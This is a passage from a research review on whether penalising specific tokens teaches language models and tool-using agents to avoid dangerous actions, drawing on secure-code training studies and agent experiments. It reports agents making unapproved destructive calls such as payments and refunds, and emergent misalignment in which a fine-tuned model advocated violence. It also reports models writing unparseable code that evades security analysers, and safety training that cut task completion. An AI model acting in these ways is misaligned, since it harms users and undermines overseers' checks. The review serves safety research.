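| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, new examples | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
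| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, new examples | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 0.487 | 0.475 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 0.604 | 0.740 |

The linear head outperformed the implicit models on every reworded or translated test, but the chat results are weaker evidence against the implicit models than they look, because most of the gap existed before the wording changed. Paraphrasing reduced performance by almost the same amount for both, 0.065 for the head and 0.067 for log probability, and translation into French hurt the head more. The paper's explanation is that new chat responses already differ in wording from the training responses while resembling them in meaning. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to distinguish a specific weakness to rewording from worse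 generalisation overall.

More strikingly, implicit models trained on RewardMATH were near chance on RewardBench's mathematics problems, although those trained on chat had reached 0.737 on the same test. The models trained on RewardMATH seem to have learned something specific to its solutions. The paper treats the difference between the two sets as a change of wording, but they could also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of errors in the wrong solutions.

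When the subject changed, the implicit models often did better, especially on code, so training on log probabilities does not always generalise worse than training a head. The paper does not explain this result.

### From rankings to commands

All these accuracies measure how well a model ranks two given responses. An agent's user cares about which command the agent writes, and a model that ranks commands well can still write bad ones. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained implicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The models ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but didn't generate a single valid route when asked for one.

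Suppose training cuts the probability of `rm -r -f data` from 0.30 to 0.20 and raises the probability of a question to the user from 0.01 to 0.02. As an implicit reward model, the agent now correctly ranks the question above the deletion, but it is still ten times as likely to delete the folder as to ask. Similarly, an accuracy of 0.02 on paraphrases doesn't mean a model would disagree with 98% of statements.

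Although the theory assumes fixed representations, its predictions mostly held in experiments that trained every parameter. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, though, and much larger ones could behave differently.

Commands also differ from the test paraphrases in how much they overlap with the penalised text. GPT-4.1 was instructed to avoid overlap in the paraphrases, whereas `rm -r -f data` repeats the program and folder names of the penalised command. A deletion through a different program might share only the folder name, so the paraphrase results are a better guide to that case. Overlap can also spread the penalty to harmless commands such as `rm -rf build`, as it may have done to the agreeing answers that began with "My".

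### Updates that spread to similar responses

Some experiments suggest that changes in probability do follow meaning to some extent. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved that one DPO step leaves the probability of any response outside the training data unchanged. Their theorem treats responses as unconnected, so they checked it on a real language model with a single training pair. After one step, the preferred response became more likely, the rejected one less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed, as predicted. But a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, which the theorem doesn't predict.

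Ren and Sutherland similarly found that rewordings of rejected responses lost probability, though more slowly than the originals. Neither result establishes whether a penalty on one command would also make its paraphrases less likely. Chat responses with similar meanings tend to share words, so the effect could have spread through shared tokens or through meaning. Kim and colleagues also found their effect for a response that training made more likely, whereas a penalty is meant to make a command less likely.

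Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later isolated that other direction in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They split each training loss into a positive part, which raises the probability of some outputs, and a negative part, which lowers the probability of others. They collected the finished model's responses to prompts held out from training. Using copies of the model saved earlier in training, they then calculated whether each part was pushing the model towards or away from those responses at each of those points.

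When a loss with only a negative part was used to make models forget selected information, it pushed towards the final responses throughout training. With DPO, the negative part had no clear influence on responses to prompts like those in the training data. On related prompts from a different dataset, it first pushed away from the final responses and later towards them. In PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods, the negative part had no stable direction and mainly offset the positive part.

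So a penalty can shape what a model writes in response to prompts it never trained on. Of these losses, the purely negative one is the closest to a bare token-level penalty, and its influence was the steadiest. But these calculations measure influence on whatever the finished model writes. A penalty that led an agent to delete folders with `-r` would score as well as one that taught it to ask the user first.

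### Broad effects of narrow training

A more ambitious argument that a token-level penalty could teach a model to avoid the action starts from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original finding by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. If the effects of training can spread from code to opinions about humanity, the effects of penalizing one way to delete a folder might also spread to another.

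The comparison is weaker than it sounds because most of these experiments make a behaviour more likely by training the model to produce whole responses, often thousands of them, whereas a token-level penalty only makes a few tokens less likely. Researchers also disagree about why the spread occurs. Domingues and colleagues list three kinds of explanation: training may strengthen a "misaligned persona" already present in the model, the model may pick up the intent that the data implies, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. If the second explanation is right, the penalty's effect would be less likely to spread, since a mask over `rf data`, unlike training that supplies reasons, gives the model very little information about why the deletion was wrong.

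Some evidence suggests that similar internal representations predict where the effects appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activations on test questions before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. It also found that training shifted the activations for training prompts and test prompts in overlapping directions. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety. Refusals also fell in other areas, and fell more where the model's early layers represented the two areas similarly. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas, trained with the ordinary likelihood loss, restored most of the lost refusals there. If the same holds for commands, a penalty should spread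 most easily between commands that the model represents similarly, which could include harmless ones.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared how bad behaviour spreads across subjects and across tasks. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), trained a model on bad responses from one combination and tested it on all the others. Bad behaviour spread more readily to a new subject with the same task than to a new task in the same subject. Deleting a folder with `-r` instead of `-rf` is clearly the same task, so the result supports the hope that a penalty on one will carry over to the other.

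Their second experiment is more relevant to paraphrases. Askin and colleagues invented an artificial language in which many token sequences can express the same idea, which they call a "step". Each task had two coherent answers, such as the first or the last step in the prompt. They trained a small model from scratch, taught it to give one answer in every cell of a new grid, and then retrained it on the other answer in a single cell. The switch spread to other subjects, most strongly when the task stayed the same. The model couldn't have learned the switch as one fixed string, because the token sequence was chosen afresh each time a step appeared. But the training data included many forms of each step, and every example showed the answer to give. A developer who penalises a single logged command gives the model only one form of it and no example of what to do instead.

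Apparent success can also depend on surface features that nobody meant to test. In the natural-language grid, Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any cell brought bad behaviour close to zero everywhere. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed at first to undo the damage, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths while keeping the content, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. Domingues and colleagues cite other work in which models passed the standard tests after a supposed cure but misbehaved again when the prompt contained a particular kind of context.

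## Experiments that penalise insecure tokens in code

The longest-running tests of masked penalties come from secure-code training, which teaches language models to write programs without security flaws. As with dangerous commands, a program's safety often depends on a few tokens, and a programmer can usually make the same mistake in several ways. Masked losses have greatly reduced flaws of the types that appear in their training data, but have mostly done less for other types. The usual score also counts many broken programs as secure.

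Researchers in this field classify flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of more than 400 types. Most score programs with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which searches code for known flaws without running it.

### Masks taken from security fixes

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, introduced masked security losses in a system called SVEN. They collected 803 pairs of functions from GitHub, covering nine types of weakness. Each pair shows the code before and after a programmer fixed a flaw. Most of the code is the same in both, so they reasoned that only the edited part determines security and built the masks by comparing the two versions.

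SVEN trains two short sequences of vectors, one for secure code and one for insecure code, without changing the language model's weights. The user places one of them before the model's input. Where the secure and insecure versions of a program differ, the losses make each version more likely with its own vectors and less likely with the other set. Where the versions are the same, another loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model wrote secure programs 59.1% of the time without either set, 92.3% with the secure vectors, and 36.8% with the insecure vectors.

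Training on every token instead of only the edited ones gave the weakest control over security. The best masks covered the changed characters in the secure version and each full changed line in the insecure version. He and Vechev needed this mixture because many fixes only add text. In one training pair, the fix passes web content through a function that neutralises malicious scripts. Every character in the insecure version also appears in the secure one, so a character-level mask for the insecure version is all zeros. A token-level penalty has no token to target when the danger is a missing step, such as an agent's failure to look inside a folder before deleting it.

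### SafeCoder and the RSA key

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeCoder, which uses the unlikelihood loss itself. For training data, its developers searched more than 145 million GitHub commits (recorded changes to a project) and used keywords and limits on the size of the change to narrow them to about 150,000. CodeQL then confirmed 1,211 fixes by finding a weakness before the change and none after it. Rebalancing and cleaning left 465 pairs of insecure and fixed programs, and SVEN's 803 brought the total to 1,268 samples, covering 25 types of weakness in six programming languages. For each new pair, GPT-4 wrote a short instruction describing what both programs do, without mentioning security.

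A standard Python library then compares the two programs token by token and marks the differences, giving a mask for each. In the newly collected data, programs average 367 tokens, of which about 9% differ, so a typical mask covers about 33 tokens. Training applies the ordinary likelihood loss to the masked tokens of the secure program and the unlikelihood loss to those of the insecure one. He and colleagues mixed these pairs with ordinary instruction data so that the model would keep its other skills.

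In one pair, both programs are responses to a request for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure program contains `bits=2048`, the recommended minimum, and the insecure one contains `bits=1024`. The loss rewards `2048` and penalises `1024`, but has no term for `512` or `768`, which would give even weaker keys.

The reward still affects those values. If each number is a single token, the two losses together push the logit of any third value j by an amount proportional to

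pⱼ · (2p_c − 1) / (1 − p_c)

where p_c is the probability of `1024`. While `1024` has more than half of the probability, this is positive, and the logit of `512` rises. Once `1024` falls below one half, the push turns downwards. The reward therefore removes much of the danger that one weak value will simply replace another. But it also pushes down `4096`, which is a safe choice, so the pair teaches the model to write `2048` more than it teaches it to avoid short keys.

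### What the penalty added

He and colleagues trained six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 60 programming tasks, each of which invites a particular weakness. They sampled 100 programs per task, discarded those that did not parse or compile, and used CodeQL to look for the target weakness in the rest. After ordinary instruction training, the models wrote secure programs 59% to 70% of the time. SafeCoder raised this to between 89% and 93%. The models' general programming ability changed little. For example, StarCoder-1B solved 19.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test, on the first attempt with SafeCoder and 20.4% without it.

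For two of the models, they also removed one part of the method at a time:

| Training | StarCoder-1B, secure | Phi-2, secure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| SafeCoder without the 465 new pairs | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| SafeCoder without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% |

The unlikelihood loss added 5.1 points for StarCoder-1B and 11.9 for Phi-2. For StarCoder-1B, most of the improvement came from rewarding the secure tokens. He et al. did not report a run with the penalty alone, so we can't tell from their results whether it would move probability to secure code or to another flaw. The masks added 12.2 points for StarCoder-1B and 10.6 for Phi-2.

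### Known weaknesses and new ones

The test tasks were new to the models, so memorised programs can't explain the gains. Three of the 42 tasks that He and colleagues created invite path traversal, a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder. After ordinary training, StarCoder-1B wrote no secure programs for these three tasks, which were in JavaScript, Ruby and Java. With SafeCoder, 99% to 100% of its programs for them were secure. The training data contained only six JavaScript pairs and four Ruby pairs for this weakness, so the model probably learned partly from examples in other languages.

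He and colleagues then tested four models on 15 tasks covering ten types of weakness that were absent from training:

| Model | Secure after ordinary training | Secure after SafeCoder | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 |
| Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 |
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 |

The average gain was 1.6 points, compared with 25.3 points for the same models on the main tasks. Mistral-7B is the exception, but the test is so small that one task changing from always insecure to always secure moves the average by 6.7 points.

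SVEN had looked better on this measure. Its secure vectors raised the share of secure programs from 53.4% to 77.1% on four new vulnerability types and from 49.1% to 57.3% on another thirteen. But a "new" type can be closely related to one in the training data. The four included buffer overflow, and SVEN's training data contained out-of-bounds reads and writes. *RESCUE* (2025), a paper on giving models relevant security knowledge as they write code, makes the same point about variants of buffer overflow. SafeCoder's training data later included three of those four types, which left fewer easy cases for its own test.

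These results support transfer to new programs with a known weakness, but little transfer to new weaknesses. Neither finding shows how a penalty on one command affects equivalent commands. A weakness such as SQL injection, in which a user's input changes a database command, can be written in many ways, so success on new programs suggests that training reached beyond the penalised tokens. However, SVEN's data had 204 pairs for SQL injection alone, each with a secure alternative, far more than one logged deletion provides. A new weakness is a different mistake rather than another spelling of the same one, so the failures there don't imply that a penalty on `-rf` would miss `-r`. A direct test would penalise `1024` and then count how often the model writes `512` or `768`.

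### Code that passes the analyser and fails to work

CodeQL detects flaws better than a text search, since a query for short keys can flag `512` as well as `1024`. But it doesn't run the program, so it measures something between the string rate and the effect rate. It can also miss flaws. He and Vechev found one missed flaw and one false alarm in the official queries they used. SafeCoder used CodeQL both to select the new training pairs and to score the results. If the model learned to write a flaw in a form that the queries miss, the test would count the code as secure.

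*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, an audit by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (January 2026), compared CodeQL's results with those of unit tests that run each program and check both its function and its security. It tested the released versions of SVEN and SafeCoder, along with PromSec, which repairs code by repeatedly revising the prompt and uses no token-level penalty. SVEN and SafeCoder each had to produce ten programs for each of 67 Python tasks, while PromSec produced one per prompt.

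| Method | No flaw found by CodeQL | Secure and working in unit tests | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL's figures are 7.4 to 21.6 times as high as those from the unit tests. The percentages are out of all expected programs, including some that SVEN and SafeCoder never produced. Even if every program that CodeQL flagged was also broken, about 50% of the programs it passed for SVEN, 44% for SafeCoder and 59% for PromSec did not work. In one case, PromSec wrote code that generated a strong 2048-bit RSA key but left out the function that the task had asked for, so the test program had nothing to call.

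Rewording the comments in the prompts also made SVEN and SafeCoder less secure by CodeQL's count. Tessa and colleagues conclude that these methods learn associations between surface patterns and security labels instead of security principles. That may be right, but this test changed the models' input and doesn't show whether a model that avoids one form of a flaw will write another form of it.

The audit is strong evidence against using static analysis as the only score, but weaker evidence that masked training breaks code. It gives no results for the original models on the same tasks, and those models were already weak at programming. Before any security training, the largest CodeGen model in the SVEN experiments solved only 18.6% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. The audit's exact rates are also uncertain, because a second analysis reports higher success rates than the unit tests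 alone, even though it supposedly required every program to pass those tests as well as CodeQL and two other security checks. This is impossible if the rule was applied as described.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, provide the missing comparison on newer models. They applied several training methods to the same models, ran unit tests and CodeQL on the same programs, and counted only those that passed both. The tasks covered SVEN's nine types of weakness. The results for five of their six models were:

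| Secure and working | Original model | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 66.5% | 75.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0% | 64.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.6% | 49.4% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.1% | 75.5% | 79.3% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 61.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |

SafeCoder improved all five by 3 to 15 points, although the share of programs that worked fell in four of them, by up to 7.4 points. Masked losses can therefore produce real gains on known weaknesses, but these gains are smaller than the roughly 30 points estimated with CodeQL alone.

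### Localised preference optimisation

The best-known successor replaces the separate reward and penalty with a comparison. In localised preference optimisation (LPO), which Hasan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, the main loss is

−log σ(β(s⁺ − s⁻) − γ)

Here s⁺ is the total log probability of the masked tokens in the secure program, divided by the program's length, and s⁻ is the same quantity for the insecure program. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between zero and one, and β and γ are constants. Training increases s⁺ relative to s⁻, with smaller updates once the gap is large. A small likelihood loss on the unmasked tokens of the secure program keeps training from degrading the rest of the code.

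GPT-4o wrote most of the training material, nearly 10,000 pairs of Python programs covering 431 types of weakness. Each pair came with an explanation of the flaw and its fix, which the models learned to write before the code. Hasan and colleagues then counted every flaw that CodeQL or a second analyser, Bandit, could find, where SafeCoder's test had looked only for the target weakness. StarCoder2-7B gave these results:

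| Training | Programs with a flaw | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on secure programs | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| LPO without masks | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the likelihood loss on other tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |

Without masks, LPO did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The version whose code had the fewest flaws solved far fewer problems. Hasan and colleagues attribute this partly to models learning to write incoherent or unparseable code, in which an analyser detects no flaws.

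Hasan and colleagues also inspected errors by hand and found that some models trained on preferences had replaced simple functions from risky libraries with wrapper functions, which call other code on the program's behalf. This is the closest these studies come to observing one surface form replace another. They treat the wrappers as needless complexity and don't report whether the wrapped versions were any safer.

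Under the stricter count, SafeCoder reduced the share of flawed programs from CodeLlama-7B only from 55.6% to 51.7% on one set of tasks, and increased it from 47.8% to 69.2% on another. The tasks and weaknesses differed from those in SafeCoder's own tests, so the stricter count isn't the only possible reason for the poor results. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, found that fine-tuning removed more weaknesses than prompting did, but that some fixes introduced new ones, often in the code added to check a user's input.

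### Attempts to reach new weaknesses

LPO seemed to generalise much better than SafeCoder. Hasan and colleagues removed every training pair whose type of weakness appeared in two test sets and trained StarCoder2-7B again. The share of flawed programs still fell from 56.3% to 16.6% on one set and from 65.8% to 18.5% on the other. With the full data, it fell to 11.4% and 12.6%. They credit the breadth of the data, which still included related weaknesses. They did not repeat the test with ordinary fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much of the transfer came from the masked loss.

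Wang and colleagues built on LPO using only SVEN's 803 pairs. They trained one copy of a model to prefer the secure programs and another to prefer the insecure ones, and recorded how each copy's weights changed. They then added the first change to the original weights and subtracted 1.5 times the second. With ordinary fine-tuning, the two changes pointed in similar directions, presumably because both copies learned much the same things about code. With LPO, they pointed in roughly opposite directions in four of six models and were almost unrelated in the other two, so the masks seem to separate what makes code secure from what the two programs in each pair share.

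On four types of weakness absent from those pairs, the method raised the share of programs that were both secure and working by 2.0 to 39.1 points. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, from 36.7% to 75.8%, but most of it came from a rise in the share of programs that worked, from 41.7% to 80.8%. The share of working programs that were secure rose only from 88.0% to 93.8%, and for the 3B version it stayed at about 92%. These results are therefore weaker evidence of transfer to new weaknesses than the 39.1-point gain suggests.

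Other recent papers describe the same difficulty. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CodeLlama-7B increased the number of flaws on a test of unseen weaknesses from 30 to at least 50, and attributes this to memorised fixes. Its own self-play method reduced the number only from 30 to 27. According to *SecPI* (2026), no earlier method of this kind had been shown to generalise strongly across types of weakness. It reports that training models to reason about security on one group of weaknesses produced substantial gains on another, and vice versa. In LPO, though, removing the written reasoning raised the share of flawed programs only from 11.4% to 12.2%, so explanations may matter less when the data already cover the weakness.

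Some researchers want to move the training signal away from individual tokens. *DeepGuard* (2026) uses representations from several of a model's layers. In one test, 80.7% of its programs were both secure and working, compared with 73.8% when it used only the last layer. A survey of code models, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), proposes training on syntax trees, which record a program's structure. The trees would omit spacing and layout, but two different functions with the same effect would still have different trees.

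Context may be a harder problem than spelling. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, compared seven ways of training a small number of added parameters, mostly on secure code alone. The best methods cut SQL injection and command injection by 92% but did less well on path traversal and hard-coded passwords. Lee and colleagues say that avoiding these flaws requires reasoning about context. SafeCoder's results on path traversal suggest that paired examples can help, at least in short programs.

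## Experiments that penalise bad tool calls

The closest controlled test of such penalties on an agent is Kovalenko and Redchych's October 2026 experiment, which also produced the unclosed tool calls and the shopping-cart failure described earlier. In the simulated shop, the penalised models made fewer irreversible calls without the user's approval than an unpenalised control, but they also completed far fewer tasks. For the unlikelihood loss, a breakdown by type of mistake suggests that penalising unapproved calls accounted for almost none of the drop in these calls.

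### Tools that declare their effects

Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated environment in which every tool carries a declaration of what it does. A pure tool only computes, a read tool looks at data, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool does something nobody can undo. Sending an email is destructive because the recipients have read it. The declaration also lists the data the tool reads and writes, and records whether calling the tool twice has the same result as calling it once. By default, the model sees each tool's name, description and parameters, but not its declaration. It also gets written instructions, which include confirming before any irreversible action.

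The simulated office used for training has 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. The shop has 17 tools, and the two sets share no tool names, argument names or types of data. A scripted user approves proposals, supplies missing information once, and otherwise ends the conversation.

A program called the verifier scores each run by replaying the model's calls on a fresh copy of the starting data. A run succeeds if it reaches the requested result, tells the user the required facts, changes nothing else and follows three safety rules. The model must get approval before every destructive call, must not repeat a write if that would create a duplicate, and must read data before changing it. Since the verifier works from declared effects, it can detect an unapproved refund as easily as an unapproved deletion. Its count of unconfirmed destructive calls is therefore closer to measuring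 how often the model causes an effect than how often it writes a particular string. However, the scripted user approves every proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong meeting, and the verifier then treats the call as confirmed.

### Pairs, spans and losses

The penalised models all started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The fine-tuning used about 6,000 correct office runs and 15,000 public examples of tool use.

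Kovalenko and Redchych then assembled 7,580 pairs of good and bad turns. Some bad turns came from deliberately wasteful runs, in which a program had established by replay that a call was unnecessary. Rules produced most of the others by changing a correct turn to include a specific mistake, such as a wrong argument, or a deletion when the model should have asked first. These pairs cover 17 types of mistake, with at most 400 pairs for each. The remaining 1,000 pairs penalise stock refusals, such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that", when the model should have called a tool.

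The penalised span runs from the first differing token to the shared ending, so its contents depend heavily on the good turn. If the bad turn is `rm -rf data` and the good turn is `rm -i data`, the span contains only `rf`, because the folder name and the closing punctuation belong to the shared ending. If the good turn is instead a question to the user, the two turns differ from the start, so the span covers the opening of the tool call, the program name and the arguments, and the penalty applies to the decision to call a tool at all.

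Two of the losses use this span. One is the unlikelihood loss, averaged over the span's tokens. The other is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which comes from research on making models forget:

L = (2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ)

Here β is 0.1, and r is the probability of the whole span under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference model, which is the fine-tuned starting point. The push weakens as the span becomes less likely than it was at the start, which is meant to prevent runaway suppression. The third loss, DPO, compares the whole good turn with the whole bad one.

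Each penalised model trained for 300 steps, with ordinary examples in half of its batches and pairs in the other half. On the pairs, the unlikelihood and NPO runs also trained on the good turn with the ordinary likelihood loss, and gave the penalty a weight of 0.3. The control continued ordinary training for 300 steps, with the same amount of positive data but no penalty. It is an imperfect match because it drew only on the ordinary training set, so its mix of good examples could differ from that of the penalised models, and because the DPO run gave the likelihood loss on good turns a weight of only 0.3.

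### Results in the shop and the office

The shop results cover 547 tasks. The office results cover 775 harder tasks, with six distracting tools and eight kinds of request that were absent from training. "Fine-tuned" is the starting point for the four models to its right.

| | Original | Fine-tuned | Control | Unlikelihood | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tasks completed | 74.4% | 82.6% | 83.7% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.1% |
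| Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop | 7 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Shop tasks with an unrequested change | 2.2% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 20.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Harder office tasks completed | 51.7% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 77.8% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Safety violations per 100 office tasks | 15 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

These results come from runs where the model could issue several dependent calls in one turn. In the shop, the four trained models ranked in the same order when they had to make one call at a time.

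Unlikelihood training clearly reduced task completion in these experiments. The unlikelihood model's completion rate on shop tasks was 20.8 points below its control's in the first run, and 16.8 points below when Kovalenko and Redchych repeated the training with another random seed. Its fall in unconfirmed calls from 24 to 16 is much less certain, since counts this small could easily differ by eight through chance. NPO also made 16 unconfirmed calls in the first run, but 53 in the second. Only DPO's fall to 5 is large enough to be convincing, and Kovalenko and Redchych didn't repeat that run with a second seed.

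The unlikelihood model was not safer overall either. It made an unrequested change in about one shop task in five. In the office tasks, it broke the safety rules about 33 times in 775 tasks, compared with about 3 times for the control. The published figures combine the three rules, so these violations could be duplicate writes or changes to unread data rather than unapproved deletions. But the training pairs included bad turns that broke each of the three rules, and the model had trained on the office tools, so the penalty failed even without a change of domain.

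DPO produced the most careful model, with no violations in the office and the fewest unrequested changes in the shop, but its success rate in the shop was 16.6 points below the control's. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a similar trade-off with DPO on whole runs. He used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks, many of them legitimate but risky requests, such as freeing disk space without deleting anything important. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores the agent separately for safety and helpfulness. He trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on half the tasks and tested them on the other half.

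Across all his training set-ups, safer models were less helpful, and the relationship was close to linear (R² = 0.77). This happened even though the training data included runs that scored well on both, such as runs where the agent gathered information and then offered the user clear options. So the loss of useful behaviour isn't unique to EffectWorld or to penalties on short spans. It also means that more careful behaviour alone is weak evidence that an agent has learned which actions to avoid.

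### Which penalties changed the behaviour

Kovalenko and Redchych also repeated the unlikelihood training on only some types of mistake. They tested these models in the shop and on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. Some of its prompts offer only tools that don't fit the request, so the model should call none of them.

| Mistakes penalised | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls | Unsuitable tools correctly left alone |
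|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 83.7% | 24 | 77.5% |
| All 18 types | 62.9% | 16 | 66.2% |
| The 17 types without refusals | 66.0% | 23 | 74.2% |
| Refusals only | 87.8% | 16 | 36.2% |

The model in the third row was trained with the penalty on unapproved destructive calls, but it still made 23 of them in the shop, almost as many as the control. The model trained only against refusals made 16, the same number as the model trained with every penalty. If the drop from 24 to 16 is real, penalising unapproved office calls does not seem to explain it.

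This is a hard test of transfer. A refund in the shop has a different effect from a deletion in the office, so the model would have to apply the approval rule to a new kind of action, not just recognise the same action written differently. At most 400 pairs, about 5% of the total, taught that rule. The fine-tuned model already made no unconfirmed destructive calls on ordinary office tasks, so the penalty had little left to correct in the office setting it came from.

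The 17 types account for most of the lost shop tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych found the largest losses where a penalised mistake resembled something the shop required. For example, success at adding several items to the cart fell from 96% to 30%. The shop has a batch tool for the cart, so a model that had learned to prefer batch tools in the office could have used it. The unlikelihood model also became worse at reporting that a product didn't exist. Its success rate fell from 72% to 28%, while the rate with NPO fell to 46%.

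Some mistakes became more common even though the pairs penalised similar ones, such as acting on a guess or claiming success too early. When a user asked for a reply to an email from someone who had never written, the control handled the request correctly 17% of the time, compared with 2% for the unlikelihood model and 6% for the NPO model. When two contacts had the same name, no model ever asked which one the user meant. The training data contained no example of that question, and penalising other guesses did not lead the models to ask it.

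The refusal penalty, by contrast, made the model less likely to decline at all, however it worded the refusal, even though the bad turns used template refusals. The model could have kept declining in different words, and the benchmark would have counted those refusals as correct, because it treats every answer without a readable tool call as a decline. This is evidence that penalising particular tokens can reduce a whole kind of behaviour.

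It probably helped that each pair also rewarded a tool call in the same situation, and that the span began where the model chose between calling a tool and replying in prose. Making the first word of a refusal less likely would discourage many other prose replies. By the same logic, a penalty on a deletion paired with a question should discourage more equivalent commands than a penalty on `rf` alone, but also more legitimate calls. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), by contrast, using NPO to erase knowledge substantially reduced how often agents called tools.

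### Caution and tool names

Ordinary fine-tuning had already cut the number of unconfirmed destructive calls Qwen3-4B made on the 498 standard office tasks from 94 to none. In the shop, though, it raised the number from 7 to 24. The original model had mostly asked before paying, cancelling or refunding, but when a user wanted to buy something, the fine-tuned models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks, depending on the training data.

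Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate confirming with the names of the office tools. To weaken this association, they retrained the model from the beginning, adding each tool's effect to its description and replacing the tool names with one of two sets of synonyms in a third of the office runs. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, and the share of purchase tasks in which the model bought only after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. The change in safety violations per task was not statistically significant. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that two sets of synonyms were too few.

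Unconfirmed calls in the shop also rose in the other fine-tuned models, from 1 to 45 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 2 to 6 for Phi-4-mini and from 2 to 39 for Falcon3-3B. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the original versions completed only 8% to 14% of shop tasks, so they had fewer chances to pay or refund without asking.

Training the model to decline unsuitable requests made the problem worse, and evidently did not teach it to ask before calling a tool. After training on one set of examples, in which the offered tools matched the topic of a request but could not fulfil it, the model avoided unsuitable tools as well as the original did. But its unconfirmed calls in the shop rose to 64, and its success on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%.

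These results are good evidence that caution learned on one set of tools may not carry over to another. They are weaker evidence that the tool names are the cause, because the shop tools also differ in their arguments and purposes, and the retraining changed names and descriptions together. A cleaner test would change only the tool names in the office.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested something much closer to this question, although they studied wrong tool choices rather than dangerous actions. They applied five published methods for reducing such errors to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B. Three train the model, and two adjust its internal activations. All five used data with the standard tool definitions. The researchers then replaced the correct tool with one that does the same job under another name.

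| Wrong tool chosen | Standard names | Equivalent tool, new name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 22.8% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after the five methods | 13.2% to 16.8% | 53.3% to 58.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, original | 19.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, after the five methods | 9.1% to 15.3% | 49.5% to 53.7% |

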